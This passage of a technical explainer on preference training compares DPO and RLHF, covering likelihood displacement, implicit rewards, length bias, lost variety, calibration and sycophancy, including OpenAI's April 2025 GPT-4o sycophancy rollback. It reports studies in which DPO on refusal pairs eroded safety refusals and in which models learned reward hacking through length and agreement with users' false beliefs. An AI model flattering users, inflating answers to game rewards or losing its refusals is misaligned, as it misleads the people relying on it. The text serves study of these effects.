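| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. In the first three rows, the two tokens in the pair had similar meanings, and some of the probability went to tokens with a different or opposite meaning. Displacement occurred in this test with only one training example and one-token answers, and it also occurred in base models that had not been fine-tuned before DPO. Earlier researchers had blamed it on long answers, on interference between many training examples or on that fine-tuning.

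This happens because of how the model turns its internal state into probabilities. It scores each token by taking the inner product of the state with that token's vector. When each response in a pair is a single token, an update moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Every other token gains or loses according to how far its own vector points in that direction. As an invented example, suppose No is chosen over Never, and the first coordinate represents agreement. Let No be (−1, 0.2), Never (−1.2, −0.1), Yes (1, 0) and Nope (−1, 0). No minus Never is (0.2, 0.3), which points towards agreement because Never is the stronger negative. The inner product of this difference with Yes is 0.2, and with Nope it is −0.2, so Yes becomes more likely relative to Nope.

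For longer answers, Razin and colleagues used the model's internal states to score how similar the two answers in a pair were. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-judged comparisons, by this score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs. The probability of the chosen answers fell more in subsets with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring subsets. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these changes.

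The same mechanism can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write pairs of answers to unsafe prompts, marked refusals as preferred, and trained the models on the pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent on the training prompts, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. Both models had already refused most of the prompts, so more than 70 per cent of the pairs consisted of two refusals. Training the models to prefer one refusal to another shifted probability to compliant answers.

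Two changes each prevented the drop: keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the least similar answers, and adding to the loss an ordinary fine-tuning term on the chosen answers. Filtering raised the refusal rate more. This experiment is an unusually bad case because it trained only on refusals and mostly on near-duplicates. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success in general chat training that displacement is often harmless there.

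In an experiment in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen answer's log probability rose slowly at first and then declined, while the rejected answer's fell throughout. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single update also raises the probability of answers similar in meaning to the chosen one but barely affects unrelated ones. It suggests that this spillover may cause displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still lists displacement as a critical problem of direct methods.

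In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to the KL penalty. They proved that the DPO loss is the same whether the penalty covers all possible answers or only those in the preference data. If it covers only those in the data, the best policy reduces each of them to at most 37 per cent of its reference probability, provided that some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward. That condition is easy to meet, because the data contains only two answers per prompt and there are a vast number outside it.

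In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's 51.8 per cent of the time after one pass over the data, 45.0 per cent after two and 34.7 per cent after four. Of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63 per cent became even less likely in each of the next three. Replacing the KL divergence with a measure that penalises such falls in probability kept the win rate at about 51 per cent throughout, although the chosen answers still became somewhat less likely. The win rates come from one model and one dataset, but they are a good reason to check the model's answers when running DPO more than once over the same pairs.

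### The implicit reward

A DPO-trained model carries a reward function with it. Rafailov and colleagues call β times the log-ratio the *implicit reward*:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Anyone who has both models can compute this score for any answer. Ranking answers to one prompt doesn't require β, because β multiplies every score equally.

Implicit rewards are not directly comparable across prompts, because they leave out β log Z(x), which differs from prompt to prompt. In the three-answer example, answer B has a reward of 1 and an implicit reward of 0.23. Suppose every answer to a second prompt has a reward of 2. The best policy for that prompt is the same as the reference model, so all the log-ratios, and all the implicit rewards, are 0. Answer B then has a higher implicit reward than any of these answers, even though its reward is lower.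 The implicit reward measures how an answer compares with what the reference model would have written for the same prompt.

More training data would not fix this, because preference pairs contain no information about a shift that affects every answer to a prompt equally. The average implicit reward over a week of logged answers can therefore change only because users asked about different things.

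The sign of the implicit reward also doesn't show how annotators judged an answer. In the worked example where both answers became less likely, the chosen answer ended with an implicit reward of −0.2. Someone who saw only that number might conclude that annotators had rejected the answer.

Because the log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, the implicit reward is one too. Each token contributes

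$$\hat r_t = \beta\big[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

The tokens with the largest contributions may not be the ones that annotators cared about. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) give several reasons in *Se-DPO*. The split of reward among tokens is not unique, since moving reward from one token to a later one can leave every answer's total unchanged. The tokens with the largest contributions early in training overlap only partly with those at the end. The contributions also fluctuate most where the reference model's uncertainty about the next token was highest, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between that uncertainty and the contributions' variance. Other researchers had already found large contributions from punctuation and line breaks.

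Zhao and colleagues still found the split useful in training. The DPO loss adds up the token contributions, and their variant reweights them by size and reliability as training proceeds. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the variant had a win rate of 50.6 per cent on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.8 per cent for DPO, but it scored lower on another chat benchmark, MT-Bench, with 6.9 out of 10 compared with 8.2 for DPO.

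A separate reward model usually judges answers better than DPO's implicit reward does. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same checkpoint on the same pairs. The separate model was more accurate on held-out comparisons and better at picking the best of several new answers. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also reports that explicit preference models classify newly generated answers more accurately than DPO's implicit one.

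### When DPO and RLHF should agree

In theory, RLHF's extra steps give it no advantage over DPO. Swamy and colleagues proved that the two methods arrive at the same policy if the optimisation is exact, the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, and the network can represent the best policy. The reward model learns only from the preference pairs, so it can lose some of their information but cannot add any.

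Real networks violate the third condition. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what can result, using a model with one adjustable parameter, θ. The model gives three answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so it can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely. The answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model starts with equal probabilities, so its average reward is 2.

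Suppose nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the first answer and the third. People mostly prefer the first, so DPO increases θ. If e^θ reaches 2, the probabilities become 0.57, 0.14 and 0.29. The best answer has lost more than half its probability, and the average reward has dropped to 1.86. This happens even with unlimited correct labels and exact optimisation. If most comparisons had been between the first two answers, DPO would have moved θ in the right direction. RLHF with an accurate reward model would move θ in the right direction in both cases, because it averages the reward over the policy's own answers rather than over the collected pairs.

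A language model has billions of parameters instead of one, but it can give far more possible answers than it has parameters. Gopalan and colleagues fix the fault by adding an adjustable correction to each answer's implicit reward during training. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of right and wrong answers from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, DPO reached 46.6 per cent accuracy on held-out questions and the corrected version reached 52.0 per cent.

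Weak reward models hurt RLHF instead. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out which method comes out ahead with unlimited data:

| | Reward model can fit the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network can represent the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy network cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

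They argue that RLHF has a further advantage when data is limited, because the reward model's task is easier. It only has to score the finished answer, while the policy has to get every token's probability right, which requires estimating at each step how good the possible continuations will be. They constructed a two-token task in which only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, the reward model's error can shrink roughly as k log d / n, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d/n. In small experiments with a 774-million-parameter model and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the reward model's advantage over DPO's implicit reward was larger with fewer comparisons.

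### Controlled comparisons

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment, summarisation and single-turn dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found it at least as good as PPO. Xu and colleagues challenged that result in 2024. They started from Llama 2 7B and used a set of human comparisons for general dialogue. GPT-4 judged the PPO model's answers better 42 per cent of the time and the DPO model's better 30 per cent of the time, with the rest tied.

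The gap was far wider on a safety dataset when the starting model had not been trained on similar data. PPO produced safe answers 99.5 per cent of the time and DPO 55.4 per cent. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe answers first raised DPO's figure to 71.8 per cent. Removing the pairs with two unsafe answers raised it to 80.8 per cent, and also removing those with two safe answers raised it to 95.8 per cent but made the answers considerably less helpful. The safety gains from these removals fit Razin and colleagues' account, since the remaining pairs each have one safe and one unsafe answer.

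Xu and colleagues also tried *iterative DPO*, which adds the fresh samples that plain DPO lacks. The current model writes new answers, a learned reward model labels them, DPO trains on the new pairs, and the cycle repeats. This reached 99.9 per cent safe answers, although PPO's answers were still much more helpful. PPO solved 22.4 per cent of competitive programming problems, compared with 15.2 per cent for the model before preference training, 3.2 per cent for iterative DPO and none for plain DPO. PPO's reward on these problems came from running real tests, so this result is weak evidence about RLHF with a learned reward.

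PPO needed careful tuning to outperform DPO. In its basic configuration with small batches, PPO cut the success rate on introductory problems in another programming benchmark from 38.6 to 18.0 per cent. Larger batches and two other adjustments raised the rate to 44.4 per cent. A team without the time or hardware for this tuning may get a better model from DPO.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues found a much smaller difference. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with both methods on the same five datasets, and PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across six categories of skill. PPO led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead in safety came almost entirely from one dataset, votes from the Chatbot Arena site. Training on that dataset with DPO reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, while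 PPO reduced it to 79.4. The choice of data mattered far more than the algorithm, as DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

Comparisons between DPO and PPO change both the optimiser and the source of the answers. In 2025, Swamy and colleagues isolated the effect of the source by using the DPO loss for both an offline and an online version. The offline version trained on the original human comparisons of summaries. For the online version, they trained a reward model on those same comparisons, sampled 25 new summaries per prompt from the policy, and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Both versions used the same starting checkpoint, hyperparameters and number of updates. GPT-4o consistently preferred the online model's summaries across three training runs. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO.

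This result contradicts Swamy and colleagues' own equivalence theorem, so they tested several explanations. If fresh samples made the optimisation easier, more of them should have helped, but nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference. The KL penalty could not explain the gap either, because both versions used the same one. The hypothesis they found the least evidence against is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, training finds a simple reward model first, then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Consistent with this, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size. This evidence comes from only one task, summarisation.

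Many current DPO recipes use a reward model and answers from the model being trained. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, had each model write five answers to every prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and worst as the pair. But OLMo 3's pairs came from other models. Both methods count as DPO, so readers can't tell from a developer's statement that it used DPO whether the model trained on its own answers or whether a reward model chose between them.

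## Effects on ordinary answers: length, variety, confidence and agreement

Preference training makes a model more likely to produce answers with the features that raters and reward models favour. These include accuracy and usefulness, but also features that nobody intended to reward, such as length, familiar phrasing, a confident tone and agreement with the user. Answers therefore improve by most measures but also change in ways that users may not want.

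### Gains in helpfulness

The InstructGPT results described earlier show the main benefits. People prefer the model's answers, and the model produces fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful.

More recent measurements often use a language model as the judge. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports an RLHF run that raised Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult chat requests, from 77.2 to 92.8. The model could already chat before this run, so the gain comes from RLHF rather than from learning to chat.

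Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured whole training pipelines in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, using 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Win rates for news summaries rose from 26–48 per cent for the base model to 83–95 per cent for the fully trained models. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, the fully trained reasoning model scored 79 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO. These gains combine the effects of several stages, so only part of them comes from preference training.

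It is less clear which method helps more. PPO beat DPO substantially in Xu and colleagues' dialogue test but by very little in Ivison and colleagues' comparison.

### Length and format

Raters often choose the longer of two answers. A reward model trained on their choices can reward length itself, and the language model can raise its score by writing more. Longer answers are sometimes better, so demonstrating this effect requires separating length from quality.

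*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes the simplest test, by Singhal and colleagues in 2024. They trained a model with a reward that depended only on answer length, and this reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had made over supervised fine-tuning. Most of the measured gain could therefore have come from longer answers, although the experiment doesn't show whether the judges were right to prefer them.

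Benchmarks can also favor longer answers. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues corrected for length differences in AlpacaEval, which uses a language model as the judge. Its correlation with the LMSYS Arena, where users vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Huang and colleagues removed the part of each reward score that was predictable from length, and the average RewardBench result of 33 reward models rose by 3.11 points. Both corrections should have made the results worse if length were a good guide to quality.

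Length bias is hard to remove from a reward model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained a standard Bradley-Terry reward model on a public preference dataset and found a correlation of 0.533 between its scores and answer length. The best correction it tested reduced the correlation only to 0.468, so length still accounted for about 22 per cent of the variance in scores, down from 28 per cent.

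A bias of this size can have a large effect during training. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, ordinary GRPO doubled the average answer length on Arena-Hard-Auto from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. The rise to 92.8 came from a variant that rescales rewards to discourage padding, and its answers averaged 1,178 tokens. RLHF can therefore improve answers without lengthening them if the developer corrects for length.

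All of these training experiments used RLHF, so they do not show whether DPO lengthens answers more or less than RLHF does. DPO has its own mechanism for lengthening answers, because its implicit reward is a sum over tokens. For example, if training raises the log probability of every token by 0.01, the log-ratio of a 400-token answer rises by 4 and that of a 100-token answer by 1. When the longer answer is the chosen one, the margin at β = 0.1 grows by 0.3, even though the model has learned nothing about what makes the answer better.

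A deployer can log the length of each answer and the number of headings, list items and bold passages. Token counts are convenient, but words or characters are safer for comparisons over time because a new model version may divide text into tokens differently. Users' requests also change, so answers to a fixed set of prompts are more informative than a weekly average. To find out whether a longer style is also better, a deployer can ask raters to compare only answers of similar length.

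### Variety: how a small β sharpens preferences

The exact solution of the RLHF objective can turn a mild preference into a near-certainty. Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B. By the Bradley-Terry formula, A's reward exceeds B's by log(p/(1 − p)). The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds by the exponential of that difference divided by β:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

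If the reference model is equally likely to give answers A and B, and 60 per cent of raters prefer A, the policy's odds of giving A over B are 1.5 to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1 the odds are about 58 to 1, so a policy limited to these two answers gives A about 98 per cent of the time.

| β | A's share when 60% of raters prefer it | A's share when 80% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 94% |
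| 0.1 | 98% | 99.9999% |

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell derive this result for both RLHF and DPO, and note that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. The model's answers would match the raters' split only at β = 1. The sharpening also applies to trivial choices. If raters slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the best policy uses it nearly every time.

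Real training only approximates this solution, and some sharpening is useful. Raters disagree about 37 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. Siding with the majority removes noise when the disagreement is error, but it makes the minority's preferred answers nearly disappear when the disagreement reflects different tastes.

Slocum and colleagues' repair splits the KL penalty into its two parts. One is the cross-entropy between the policy and the reference model, which keeps answers plausible to the reference model. The other is the policy's own entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Giving entropy its own coefficient, α, changes the objective to

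$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

When α equals β, this is ordinary RLHF. A larger α flattens the distribution over whole answers, whereas the usual temperature setting flattens the distribution over each next token.

Slocum and colleagues asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, and the DPO model repeatedly used the name Dr Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, it produced more names but also strings that were not words. Their new method increased variety with much less damage to the text. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, it beat DPO by 10 per cent when each model had 128 attempts. Ordinary DPO did best on the easy and medium problems, where concentrating on the most likely approach helps.

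An experiment on survey answers showed the same shift towards the majority. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, trained Qwen3.5-2B on people's responses to opinion questions and measured how far its predictions were from the actual distribution of answers. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this distance from 0.066 to 0.048. GRPO, which rewarded the model for matching one person's answer at a time, increased it to 0.104. The reward was based on an exact match rather than a learned score, so this is evidence about reward maximisation in general.

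Preference data can add to the narrowing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people prefer familiar text, a tendency they call *typicality bias*. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer that a base model assigned a higher probability.

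If the reward includes the reference log probability with a weight τ, the best policy raises each reference probability to the power 1 + τ/β before applying the rest of the reward. With τ and β both at 0.1, that power is 2, so two equally good answers with reference shares of 60 and 40 per cent would end up at 69 and 31 per cent. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates τ at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. These estimates use log probabilities per token, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size over a whole answer.

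### Where variety is lost

In 2024, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across answers to different prompts. Later work shows that preference training is only one of the causes. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and compared their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each training stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

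| Olmo 3 line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Final reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think line learned from reasoning examples written by two teacher models and lost most of its variety before DPO began. The Instruct line's fine-tuning data came from more sources, so the model had more variety left for DPO to remove. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data determines the training stage at which variety is lost. Their experiment has no RLHF stage, so it cannot show whether RLHF or DPO reduces variety more.

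Findings from other models differ on which training stage reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the stage that reduces variety most differs between model families, and some models are more varied than the human text they should match. A deployer who finds repetitive answers therefore cannot assume that preference training caused them.

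The Think model used a wider range of phrases to tell more similar stories. Its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The judge still preferred its stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time.

Some variety is lost because the model makes fewer mistakes. The base model solved 56 per cent of GSM8K problems per attempt and the Think model 93 per cent. But on maths tasks, 57 to 64 per cent of the narrowing remained when only correct answers were compared. The loss of variety makes it less useful to sample several answers and take a majority vote. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24 per cent and the Think model's by only 0.4 per cent.

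### Similar answers from different models

Different models also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 models. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

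Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same prompt will look similar even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a form. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent exceeded the 0.8 similarity threshold. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

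Neither study collected human answers for comparison. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett that did. On standard creativity tasks, models' answers were substantially more alike than people's, even after a correction for answer structure. This strengthens the case that models are unusually uniform but does not show that preference training is the reason. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and contamination with synthetic text as possible explanations.

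Researchers also disagree about whether users can recover variety by prompting. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, and measured 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing as with a direct request. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this method did about as well as asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse. Schaeffer and colleagues also increased variety by changing the prompt, but Karouzos and colleagues argue that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone, because turning off a model's written reasoning did not change the variety of its answers. That test ruled out only one change in format, so prompts that ask for alternatives may still help.

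Changing the temperature is less promising. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose uniformly at random gave the same option in more than 94 per cent of calls. For some prompts, the favoured option led by more than 14 in log probability, or odds of over a million to one. A temperature of 2 would reduce those odds only to about 1,100 to one.

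An ordinary log holds one answer per request, so a deployer cannot tell from it how much answers to the same request vary. To measure this, a deployer can send a fixed prompt many times at the same settings and record the average distance between the answers' embeddings. For countable details, such as characters' names, a simpler measure is the *effective number*, the exponential of the distribution's entropy. If 80 of 100 stories have a heroine called Elara and two other names appear 10 times each, the effective number of names is 1.9. A deployer can also count names across different users' stories, so repeated names are one of the few signs of lost variety that can be found in ordinary traffic.

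### Confidence

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. Researchers commonly take the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence. They can also ask the model to state a figure. To measure the mismatch, they sort answers into bins by confidence and compute the *expected calibration error*:

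$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.9, of which 70 per cent are right, and 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.6, of which 55 per cent are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.14.

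Preference training can raise this error. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models used with PPO often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not the answers are correct. The sharpening described above has a similar effect because it gives the preferred answer a very high probability regardless of how often that answer is right.

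Overconfidence also has causes outside preference training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to benchmarks that give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy. The chat format also contributes, because models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it.

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Olmo 2 7B checkpoints on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. The table gives the calibration error for two measures of confidence.

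| Checkpoint | Token probabilities | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.163 | 0.300 |
| After DPO | 0.196 | 0.227 |
| After final reinforcement learning | 0.212 | 0.205 |

Token probabilities became less reliable at each training stage, although most of the error was present before DPO. The confidence the model stated when asked became more reliable. Tan and colleagues link this improvement to the model's ability to follow instructions, which stated confidence depends on.

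The most direct comparison, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), trained Qwen3-4B on identical data with three methods. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO both made calibration worse. For two of the tasks, the rejected answers in the DPO pairs were empty strings, which is far from how developers normally build such pairs. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found instead that GRPO left an already overconfident model about as overconfident as before, while making it more accurate than supervised fine-tuning did. Neither paper shows whether RLHF with a learned reward model harms calibration more or less than DPO.

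Developers can improve calibration during training. Slocum and colleagues found that DPO made a model less calibrated on two multiple-choice tests, but that using a higher entropy coefficient made it better calibrated than it was before DPO, with about the same accuracy. Other researchers have adjusted the reward model's bias towards confidence or fine-tuned models for calibration.

Temperature scaling rescales a finished model's probabilities to fit a set of questions with known answers. It reduced the error of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on TriviaQA from 0.173 to 0.023. But when Tan and colleagues applied a temperature fitted on one dataset to another, the error was 0.089 higher on average.

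The paper's own method works without a set of correct answers. The trained model writes the answer, and the base model then computes the average probability of the answer's tokens. This reduced the same model's error on TriviaQA to 0.031. On SQuAD, another set of questions, the error fell from 0.526 to 0.296, so the corrected confidence was still far too high. The method requires access to the weights and either an extra pass through the base model or a small component trained to approximate that pass. It was tested only on short factual answers.

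A deployer can log the average token probability of each answer where the model or API provides it. To detect overconfidence, someone must also grade a sample of the answers as right or wrong. Comparing these grades with the logged probabilities gives the calibration error.

### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy*, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false, can start in the preference data. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analyzed Anthropic's HH-RLHF data in 2024 and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

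Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on such data makes a model more sycophantic. Under the exact solution, training multiplies the odds that the model agrees with a false belief by the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers, divided by the same average over correcting answers. Suppose a model agrees 20 per cent of the time before training, and every agreeing answer scores 1 point higher than every correcting one. Training raises the rate to 40 per cent at β = 1 and 65 per cent at β = 0.5. If the model never agrees with the false belief before training, the rate stays at zero.

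To find out how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on about 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

Next, they sampled several answers from a fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. With more samples, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than its fine-tuned starting point. These results support the proposed mechanism, but they measured the reward using answers produced under explicit instructions to agree or correct, and real answers are often less clear-cut.

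A developer could subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward on prompts that contain a false belief. This requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy trained against an imperfect one may learn to exploit its errors. A preference for agreement in the preference pairs would also enter DPO's implicit reward. The experiments cover reward models and RLHF, so they do not measure how strongly that preference would affect a model trained with DPO.

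### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of sycophancy in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it in detail. The company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

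The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift by favouring agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of a user also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

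The usual checks before release did not stop the update:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good, but none tracked sycophancy specifically |
| A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users | Those users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |

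OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but it had not explicitly asked the expert testers to look for it. Some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users than to the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, and the update had added those same ratings to the reward, so a model that had learned to get approval would tend to do well. The ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this produces more sycophancy than using independent raters, because people with a mistaken belief are likely to favour answers that agree with it.

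Late on Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter statement, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its fuller account, OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process, treating behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good, and giving hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users.

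OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. It is therefore unknown how much of the change came from that signal rather than the rest of the update. Records from those days are also hard to interpret, because a change to the system prompt could have changed ChatGPT's answers on Sunday night while the model's weights stayed the same.

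A rising share of thumbs-up ratings in a deployer's log may thus reflect better answers, more flattering ones or both. How often the model agrees with users is not much better as a measure, because users are often right. The deployer can get a clearer measure from paired prompts, asking a factual question once by itself and once with a wrong answer attached, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". If the model gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time without the suggestion and 25 per cent with it, the difference of 20 percentage points measures how far the model defers to the user. The deployer can also ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer and record how often the model abandons it.

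## Effects on safety: refusals and where in an answer they form

Preference training teaches a model to decline some requests, and a refusal the model writes as a result is called a *trained refusal*. A separate safety system can also impose a *classifier block*, which may look much the same to the user. If training goes wrong, the model may help with something harmful (*harmful compliance*) or decline something harmless (*needless refusal*, or over-refusal).

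### How preference pairs teach a model to decline

Annotators who want a helpful answer often choose differently from those who want a safe one, so some developers collect the two judgements separately. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this. For the helpfulness data, crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary tasks and picked the better of two answers at each turn. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful answers (*red teaming*) and picked the more harmful of the two.

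Reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance on the other kind. This makes sense if evasive answers tend to win harmlessness comparisons and lose helpfulness comparisons. Training on a mixture of both largely solved the problem, and larger reward models were less sensitive to the proportions. Language models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than those trained on both. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, starts from such helpfulness-only models and trains them to be harmless with feedback from a model instead of from people.

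Bai and colleagues note a weakness in their harmlessness data. Crowdworkers picked the worse answer at every turn, so their conversations became less and less desirable. The resulting data covered bad behaviour thoroughly but was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

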